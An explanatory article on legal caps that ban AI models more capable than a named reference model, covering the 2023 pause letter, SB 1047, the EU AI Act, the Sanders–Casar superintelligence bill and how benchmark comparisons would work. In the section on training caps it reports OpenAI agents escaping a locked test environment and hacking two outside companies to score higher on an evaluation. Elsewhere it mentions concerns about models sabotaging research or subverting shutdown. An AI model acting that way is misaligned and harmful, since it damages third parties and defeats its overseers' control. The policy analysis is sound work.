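# Legal limits on AI models more capable than a reference model

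## What a limit set at a reference model means

A capability cap is a legal ban on AI models more capable than a named existing one, the reference model. If a government chose GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, developers could keep building systems up to GPT-4's level but nothing stronger. No such general limit appears to be in force anywhere. The idea entered public debate in 2023 and returned in 2026, when more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to deliberately slow AI development.

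### Basic terms

A model such as GPT-4 begins as a very large set of numbers. During training, computers run the model on text and other data, compare its output with the desired output, and adjust the numbers slightly so that the next attempt comes closer. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan for combining them, make up the working model. Anyone with a copy of both and enough hardware can run it.

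Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. A compute threshold is a legal line set at some amount of training compute. Compute is used as a proxy for capability, which nobody can test until the model exists. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the training run, and labels the estimate low-precision.

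Once a model exists, testers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. The results depend partly on elicitation, the use of prompts, tools and computing time to get the model's best performance. A single benchmark also stops being useful when every leading model scores near the top. Epoch AI therefore publishes a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The scale is arbitrary (Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so only the differences between models are meaningful. A highly specialised model may score low on the index but be very capable in its own field, which is a problem for any law that relies on a single number.

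Most companies keep their model weights private and sell access through their own servers, so they can turn users away, watch for misuse and switch a model off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and no one can withdraw the copies afterwards.

Capability also spreads through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several models made this way from its R1 system. Epoch AI reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and that a Qwen model of the same size with further training on R1's outputs scored 62%.

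### How a cap differs from other rules

Under a capability cap, a developer commits an offence by exceeding the reference model's capability. The authorities do not have to show that the new model would harm anyone, and evidence that it is harmless is no defence.

A duty to test does not limit how capable a model can be. A company that ran the tests and dealt with any problems they revealed could go on to build a more capable model. In July 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). A duty to report requires even less, because the developer can continue its work after telling a regulator what it is training or how much computing power it has.

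Officials may instead have the power to block a model because they expect it to cause harm. Export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in mid-2026 (Fortune, 2026), but that action applied to named models and set no general limit. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively proposes a broader harm-based rule. Independent assessors would estimate the risk that each company's operations pose to humanity's survival or control over its future, and the government would require companies to keep that risk below a threshold, such as 1% a month.

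A capability cap blocks safe models above it and allows dangerous ones below it. Good assessors who judged harm instead could avoid both mistakes, but their verdicts would be judgement calls. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies would press assessors for lenient findings and that a hostile government could abuse this system more easily than it could a rule about quantities.

A pause on all development is broader than a cap, since it would also stop developers working far below the frontier. *Section by Section*, a summary of the proposed Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, describes a halt to building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. That would restrict the supply of computing power, but a company with enough existing capacity could still train the strongest model in the world. Proposals to outlaw superintelligence,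 such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, describe the forbidden level in words rather than by comparison with an existing model.

### Training, release and internal use

Lawmakers could apply a cap at several points in a model's life, and the choice decides which dangers the law reaches.

A training cap forbids making the model at all, so it addresses two dangers that arise as soon as the weights exist: thieves may copy them, or the model may do damage while still inside the company. OpenAI disclosed an example of the second danger on 21 July 2026. Its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The AI Daily Brief adds that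 the unreleased model involved was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release, so a ban on releasing it would not have prevented the incident.

A release cap lets the developer build and use the model but forbids giving outsiders access to it. Its main purpose is to prevent open-weight publication, which is irreversible, but it also targets misuse by customers and distillation by competitors.

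That freedom matters more as more AI research is done by AI. A limit on internal use addresses the risk that models will speed up the development of their successors beyond what people can follow. The AI Futures Project suggests that, for AI research, companies should use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The group argues that this would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape the next model to its own ends, and that the public would probably get new models before the laboratories used them internally. Auditors would have to decide whether a model's activity counted as AI research. Such auditing is untried, but the group thinks it "seems doable with some iteration".

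### The pause letter of 2023

The best-known proposal for a limit at a reference model is Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the chief executives of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. The total later passed 31,000.

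The signatories wanted a temporary training cap with a fixed reference, one that does not change as the technology advances. Models already on sale could remain on sale, and research below the cap could continue. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". During it, the laboratories would work with independent experts on shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, a certification system, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

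The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) responds to the objection that nobody knew what the letter meant by "more powerful than GPT-4". It says that most researchers regarded training compute as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold. Elsewhere it describes the target as models "larger than GPT-4". Power, size and compute are different quantities, and a model could exceed GPT-4 on one while staying below it on another.

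No moratorium followed. The Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO called on governments to adopt an ethical framework for AI, but the companies went on training. Whether they trained a model more powerful than GPT-4 within the six months depends on the measure. On the index, no released model overtook GPT-4 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes. By compute, Google passed GPT-4 earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, more than twice the estimate for GPT-4.

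### How the GPT-4 line aged

GPT-4 is now far behind the most capable models, and much cheaper models have passed it. The table gives Epoch AI's index scores, and its compute estimates where it has published them.

| Model | Released | Access | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Company's servers | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open weights | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.0 |
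| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Open weights | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | Open weights | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 131.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open weights | No estimate | 152.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Company's servers | No estimate | 161.0 |

GPT-4's confidence interval runs from about 121 to 133 and overlaps those of Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-V3, so their lead over GPT-4 is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1's interval lies entirely above GPT-4's, and it used roughly a sixth of the compute. By November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

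Small models now outperform much larger models from a few years ago. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had an estimated 1.8 trillion weights and scored 31% on GPQA-Diamond. In August 2025 the Chinese company Tencent released a model with about 4 billion weights that scored 61%. Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models equal to the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. Developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

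All this happened without a cap, so it isn't evidence of what a cap would have done. A worldwide ban that everyone obeyed would have left GPT-4 as the most capable model. But without one, a given level of capability quickly became cheaper to reach, which changes what a fixed reference covers. In 2023 the institute's staff could describe their call as addressing "a very small pool of actors". If the same wording were a permanent law in 2026, it would cover developers in several countries and model files already on private computers. It would also forbid products no longer considered advanced, such as GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in a family that OpenAI released in April 2025, which scored 130.9.

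A compute limit also becomes outdated. Models below it improve, as Gemma 3 did with about a ninth of GPT-4's compute, and a growing number of models exceed it. Epoch AI estimated that the first model over 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, appeared in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

A fixed reference model now goes out of date faster than it did in 2023. The top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a reference fixed at Fable 5 would trail an unrestricted frontier by 14 points after one year, more than the 11 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5. The institute's staff argued in 2023 that six months was too short for others to catch up, but in 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. One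 way to keep the reference relevant is to move it with the field, as the nine-month rule for internal use would, but this also lets capability keep rising.

### From a pause to pacing

The July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", did not name a reference model. Its signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, recorded 1,224 signatures a day after publication, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. He stressed that the request was to prepare mechanisms, not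 to slow down immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

Critics replied that the signatories could stop their own work, that incumbents would benefit from rules against newcomers, and that China would not wait. Later events partly support the signatories' point about competition. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training to investigate unauthorised actions by their models, and that both were also said to be working on more powerful ones. That month, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework, in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

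The week after the letter, the AI Futures Project defined pacing as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed", in one country or internationally. A capability cap is a form of pacing in which the law delays that development until legislators or regulators raise the limit. The group would prefer to start with a temporary pause, then set minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (perhaps 70%) and for openly published safety research (perhaps 25%), using a capability index to judge whether the shares need changing. It would begin strict pacing at a capability level that no existing model marks, roughly when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI.

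To turn any of this into a working cap, legislators would have to specify a reference model that a court can identify, a test for whether another model exceeds it, a means of enforcement, and whom the limit binds. The signatories of 2023 had a reference model, but they offered only a suggestion about compute as the test. They hoped governments would step in to enforce the limit, and they identified those bound by it only as "all AI labs".

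## Writing the reference into a legal text

A capability cap could be as short as one sentence: "No person may train or release a model more capable than model X." This example does not come from any bill. A developer's lawyer could not advise on it, and a prosecutor could hardly prove a breach, until most of its words were defined.

### Repairing a one-sentence ban

The clause has to identify one set of weights on one date, because a product name usually covers several sets. OpenAI sold March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and their abilities differed. A drafter could identify the weights by a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The regulator would also need a sealed copy of the weights, so that new models could still be tested against the reference model if its developer deleted it.

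How capable X is depends on what testers let it use. The same weights usually score higher with a web browser, a place to run code and time for a thousand attempts than with one quick answer, so X and the model compared with it need the same tools and computing budget. Even then, the comparison changes over the years, because people keep finding better ways to get work out of old models. If the regulator keeps X's original score but tests new models with the new methods, a model no better than X may exceed the limit. Retesting X with every new method seems fairer, but a legislator who chose it would have to accept that the limit would gradually rise.

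Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses to write attack code may do badly on a hacking test even though it has the skill, and users may later find a way round the refusal. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, addressed this problem in its reporting rules for developers of the most advanced models. Its definition covered models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards", according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. A cap would need to apply the same rule to both the reference model and the model being compared with it.

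A law that bans models "more capable" than a reference model needs to name the tasks it means. If it bans any model that beats the reference model at any task, it bans one that is better only at translating Welsh. If it limits only the overall score, a developer could legally build a model that is mediocre at most tasks but far better than the reference model at breaking into computers. A drafter could forbid a model from exceeding the reference model either in overall score or in any of a few listed fields, such as cyberattack and biological weapons.

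Somebody must then decide whether a model is more capable than the reference model. Under the final version of SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, one part of the test was the cost of training "as reasonably assessed by the developer". That may work for a cost, which can be checked against invoices. But a developer judging its own model's capability has an obvious interest in the result and a lot of freedom in how to test. If a regulator decides afterwards instead, the developer learns only then whether it has committed an offence. A binding ruling in advance would solve this problem for release, but not for training, where the law needs a proxy such as a compute threshold.

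Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, raises the question of when an old model becomes a new one. The final SB 1047 covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training is below 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cap that used SB 1047's figure would miss training that uses far less compute but matters a great deal, such as the distillation of DeepSeek-R1 into a Qwen model.

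Drafters also need to consider the word "person." American courts generally presume that it does not include the government, so the armed forces could probably train a model that was illegal for everyone else.

With most of these repairs, the illustrative clause might read:

> No person or public body may train, keep or give others access to an AI model that outscores model X by more than the margin of error on the scheduled tests, overall or in any scheduled field. "Model X" means the weights deposited with the Office on [date]. The Office shall test both models without safeguards, with the same tools and computing budget, and after further training costing up to $1 million. A developer may rely on the Office's written finding that a model is within the limit.

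A court could apply this, at least to a finished model. But somebody has to set and later revise the schedule of tests, the budget and the $1 million figure, and those choices make up much of the real decision.

### Fixed, dated and moving references

The 2023 pause letter and the clause above both use a named model as the reference. This gives developers certainty, because they can find out where the limit is before spending money, and it stays there until someone changes the law. But a fixed reference becomes outdated, as GPT-4 did, and a rule written for a handful of companies ends up applying to many more.

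The California Senate used a reference tied to a year in the version of SB 1047 that it passed in May 2024. That version imposed safety duties on developers rather than capping capability, but a cap could use the same wording. It covered a model if its training compute exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, or if it was trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, as judged by commonly used benchmarks. The Institute for Law and AI describes the second test as an attempt to future-proof the bill. Better algorithms would let later developers reach the 2024 level with less compute, and the bill would still cover them.

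Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025, so there may have been no 2024 model of that size to use as the reference, and a court might have had to imagine how one would have performed. The phrase "reasonably be expected" also makes the legal question a forecast, so the rule can apply before training, but people can honestly disagree about the answer. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The May version would have continued to cover capable models even if they were cheap to train, but under the final version, models would have fallen outside the law as computing became cheaper.

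The EU's AI Act uses a moving reference. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model with such capabilities counts as having "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

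The presumption already covers different models from the definition. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 is above the compute threshold, although its index score is 35 points below Claude Fable 5's. DeepSeek-R1 is more capable than GPT-4 but used only about a third of the compute that triggers the presumption. The Commission may change the threshold and add benchmarks as the technology improves.

A moving reference suits a duty, because whoever builds the new best model automatically takes on the duty. It works badly as a ban. Taken literally, a ban on models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones would outlaw those models too. If a legislator deleted "match", the ban's effect would depend on when the comparison was made. Comparing a new model with all the models available after its release would forbid nothing, because a model cannot exceed a group that includes it. Comparing it with those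 available the day before would forbid any more capable model. The limit would then stay fixed as long as everyone obeyed, unless a developer outside the law's reach released a better model.

The limit could also rise in small permitted steps if each new release becomes the reference. Suppose the regulator allows for measurement error by tolerating a model 3 points above the reference on Epoch AI's index, and developers release a model at the edge of that tolerance every three months. The limit would then rise by 12 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that the top score has risen without a cap. In general, with a starting reference score of R and a tolerance of t points, the best lawful model after n such releases scores R + nt. If the reference is fixed, no lawful model can score above R + t. The tolerance could not be very small, since the confidence interval for GPT-4 alone spans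 about 12 points.

A legislator could also make the reference move more slowly, by tying it to a list of models that regulators believe they understand. The Institute for Law and AI points to the US Toxic Substances Control Act, under which companies need clearance to manufacture a "new chemical substance", meaning any substance missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's list of known ones. With a similar list for AI, the limit would move only as regulators came to understand more models, and someone would still have to decide what counts as understanding a model.

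### People as the reference

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses human ability as the reference. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it in full on 23 September. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Legislators in the United Kingdom have a bill with the same aim, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

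The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

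A human baseline doesn't go out of date the way GPT-4 did, but it needs as much further definition as model X. The drafter has to choose between an average adult and the best specialist in each field, and between a person working alone and one using a computer or even an AI model. A ban that starts where AI can "match" humans would also cover artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in the common sense of AI about as capable as people. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the proposed ban's target as AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains", which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

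The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). The first of the six listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason and Roll Call identify four others: circumventing restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and self-modification. The sponsors' first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), also includes "subverting shutdown commands" among the forbidden abilities. The ban is much wider than a release cap because nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one listed trait, and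 deployment would include internal use.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and obtain approval before releasing it to the public. The department, with a board of expert advisers, would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

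### Would the bill outlaw existing AI?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that it would, relying largely on the sponsors' own words. In September the sponsors said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are listed traits. The magazine also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated in November that progress by Anthropic's models on clearly defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed since an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Even if a doubling doesn't count as "greatly" accelerating research, a model that automates research is covered at any speed.

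The definition of superintelligence may itself be a problem. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, Astra arguably "matched" human performance and would have been illegal under the bill without any reference to precursors.

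Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems. That answers a different complaint, because the pause and the ban on precursor traits are separate provisions. A better reply is that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to repair a model instead of destroying it. However, the sponsors' summary mentions no exemption for models already in use and no grace period for repairing them. A ban on possession would also apply to people who had downloaded an open-weight model with a listed trait.

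The objection holds for the strongest existing models, if the sponsors described those models correctly. It is weaker for ordinary software, although a broad reading of "deceive humans" could extend the ban to quite modest chatbots. Some supporters may want the leading models gone, but Sanders's complaint that companies would "make these products even more advanced" suggests he mainly wanted to stop further progress. A cap set at a named model would do that and leave existing products alone. The sponsors' wording goes further, and the penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, so a developer could go to prison for ignoring a known risk that its model had one of the traits.

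### Outcomes or listed features

Part of the difficulty comes from an older dispute about what a ban should describe. Many campaigners define what they want banned by its outcome. In October 2025, according to the wiki article *Superintelligence ban*, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The second definition in the Sanders–Casar bill, about disempowering humanity, is also based on outcome.

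A rule that bans an outcome targets what people fear, and engineers cannot escape it by redesigning a product. But nobody can observe the outcome in time. A company lawyer who asks whether next month's training run could disempower humanity will be asking engineers who already believe it couldn't, and a prosecutor who disagrees will have little evidence to show a jury.

Listed features give both of them something to test, but the features may have little to do with the harm. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 is the standard example. It banned certain guns by make and model, along with copies of them, and covered others if they had enough features from a list that included bayonet mounts and flash suppressors. Manufacturers removed the features and kept selling similar rifles until the law expired in 2004. Nuclear controls have worked better, partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or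 plutonium, which are hard to make unnoticed.

The dispute therefore depends largely on whether dangerous AI has a comparable bottleneck. Casar's preferred candidate seems to be recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. In November he proposed a "skinny bill" against it, which he thought might attract Republicans. Yet Reason found that the September bill uses the term only once and never defines it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether the term would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, doubts that anyone could say what such a ban prohibited unless a definition settled these cases.

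A drafter can add a general prohibition to the list, as the phrase "could lead to" appears to do in the Sanders–Casar bill. This closes loopholes but loses the certainty that the list was meant to provide. A reference-model cap depends only on whether a model performs better than X, so regulators don't need a theory of which abilities are dangerous.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman propose another human reference in OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes, and developers should have to show "that sufficient safeguards are in place" before going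 beyond successive capability thresholds.

Neither principle contains a number. The limit could move because someone revises it or because people become more capable, perhaps with the help of AI. The second principle works like a licensing rule, since a developer with good enough safeguards may pass each threshold in turn. Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is too harsh if regulators set the thresholds and sometimes refuse permission, but neither principle requires them to refuse.

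Downes reports that the essay refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing evenly among ten, so lower scores are better. Perplexity allows precise comparison of models on the same text. But to use it for a limit "relative to people", a regulator would have to know which perplexity score corresponds to which level of human ability, and would still have to account for tools and later fine-tuning.

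OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds" for AI systems, but said they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

### Who writes the definition and who updates it

In most legal systems, a legislature and an agency would have to divide the work of writing the definition. The Institute for Law and AI analyses the choice between statute and regulation for the United States. A definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, but Congress is slow to amend it. An agency can write a more detailed definition, draw on its own experts and revise the text more easily, provided a statute gives it the power. The institute notes that Congress can combine the two, with a general definition in the statute and a technical one in regulations.

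The study also compares the things that a definition can refer to:

| Element | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, model size, data | Developers can measure or estimate it before training | Only a proxy for capability, and efficient new models slip under it |
| Capability | Stays relevant as algorithms improve | Hard to measure, and usually unknown until after training |
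| Risk | Can leave out capable but harmless models | Even harder to measure than capability |
| Novelty | Covers dangers that nobody has foreseen | Needs a proxy or an official to say what is new |
| Use, such as number of users | Shows how far some harms could spread | Says too little about a model to stand alone |

Objective tests that need frequent revision fit better in regulations, while statutes more typically describe capability in broad terms. This suggests that a legislature setting a capability cap should identify model X and the conditions for replacing it, and leave the tests, tools and computing budgets to an agency.

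Revising a US regulation normally takes several months to several years. The agency publishes a proposal, collects and answers public comments, and publishes the final rule, which takes effect 30 to 60 days later. For economically significant rules, review by a White House office typically adds months. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", and the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on advanced chips in October 2023. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline.

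The wording of the agency's authority has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* ended the doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a 2010 Department of Energy decision that the statutory term "small electric motor" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor over 1 horsepower was not small, and lost because the court deferred to the department. A court today would decide for itself which reading was better. It could therefore reject an agency's updated meaning of "more capable than model X" if the statute did not expressly permit the update. Even express permission can be too narrow, because a power to change a compute figure might not allow the agency to switch to a different measure after a technical breakthrough.

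Late updates can leave a cap stricter or looser than intended. If the agency is slow to replace model X with a stronger reference, the law stays stricter than the legislature may have wanted. If it is slow to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve, the law becomes looser because developers can exceed X without crossing the threshold. To cover a missed deadline, the final SB 1047 would have kept its original compute figures in force after 1 January 2027 unless a state agency adopted new ones. The same fallback in a cap would keep the ban on models above X from lapsing, but it would not lower a compute threshold that had become too high.

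## Testing whether a model exceeds the reference

The illustrative clause forbids any model that "outscores model X by more than the margin of error" and leaves the testing to an Office. The Office would take the deposited weights of model X, obtain the new model (the candidate) from its developer after training, and test the two against each other.

### Comparing two models

The Office first chooses tasks whose answers can be scored. Model X should pass some of them and fail others, because a better model can't score higher if X passes them all, and a slightly better model may well fail them all if X does.

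The next step is to fix the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and ranks them on its Intelligence Index, uses the same prompting strategy and scoring rules for every model. In its benchmark of long office projects, a model can take up to 500 turns per task, run code and read the supplied files, but has no internet access.

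Equal treatment is hard to define when models differ in cost. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied on the index at 53 points, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). If the Office gave each model $3.26 per task, Fable 5.1 would probably score below 53. The illustrative clause requires the same computing budget for both models, which makes the cheaper one look more capable. Looking more capable is a disadvantage under a cap, so the developer of the more efficient model would be the one to object.

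Both models then do the tasks, often several times, because a model may answer the same question differently on each attempt. A program can mark answers that are plainly right or wrong. Longer pieces of work need judges, which are now often AI models. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that scores rose slightly when it upgraded its grading models in August 2026. To keep results comparable over many years, the Office would have to preserve the judges as well as model X.

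Finally, the Office combines the scores and estimates how far off the result could be. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average. Version 5.0.1 of its index covers nine evaluations and weights four categories equally: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. A court could easily follow that calculation, but the weights are a matter of opinion, and the method can't compare models that took different tests.

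### The formula behind the Epoch index

Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, gets round this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each exam is at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, applied the approach to AI models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula, which in simplified notation is:

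p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- p is the score, from 0 to 1, that the formula predicts for one model on one benchmark. For a typical task in the benchmark, it is roughly the chance of success.
- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

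When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, and the predicted score is 72%. For a model with an ECI of 152, it is 80%. ARC-AGI separates these two models better than WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks with the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, on which they would score 59% and 63%.

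Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of benchmark results, allowing for some benchmarks being noisier than others. It publishes each model's average estimate with a 90% interval. If the statistical assumptions hold, the true value has a 5% chance of lying below the interval and 5% of lying above it. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model gets a score only if at least four of its results fall between 10% and 90%. ProPakistani reported that the index ranked 198 models when Claude Fable 5 took first place, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

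A one-point lead means little because the intervals are several points wide. The table shows leading models from 2024 and 2025. The figures come from Epoch AI's work on the frontier trend, except those for Gemini 3 Pro, which come from its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
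| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |

The intervals of the first two models overlap, and so do those of the second and third. Gemini 3 Pro's interval lies entirely above GPT-5's score of 150.

GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch AI uses it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to fix the scale. The uncertainty about GPT-5's capability appears instead in the other models' intervals, which describe their positions relative to those two. This would make GPT-5 a convenient reference model. For most other reference models, the Office would have to go back to the underlying calculation, because two published intervals don't show how correlated their errors are.

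### Who has to prove what

Suppose the reference model scores 150 and the candidate 152, each with a standard error of 2. The standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate, and Gemini 3 Pro's interval implies one of about 2 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, so the measured lead of 2 points is only 0.7 standard errors. If the errors are also normally distributed and we know nothing else about the models, the candidate has about a 76% chance of being better.

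Whether that makes the candidate illegal depends on who has to prove their case and to what standard. Courts don't attach a number to "beyond reasonable doubt", so the 95% in the table represents any strict standard.

| Who must prove their case | Standard | Probability they can show | Verdict on the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator: it exceeds the reference | More likely than not | 76% | Illegal |
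| Regulator: it exceeds the reference | 95% | 76% | Legal |
| Developer: it does not exceed the reference | More likely than not | 24% | Illegal |
| Developer: it does not exceed the reference | 95% | 24% | Illegal |

If the standard is "more likely than not", as in most civil cases, it makes no difference here which side bears the burden of proof. Under the strict standard, neither side can prove its case, so the side that bears the burden loses.

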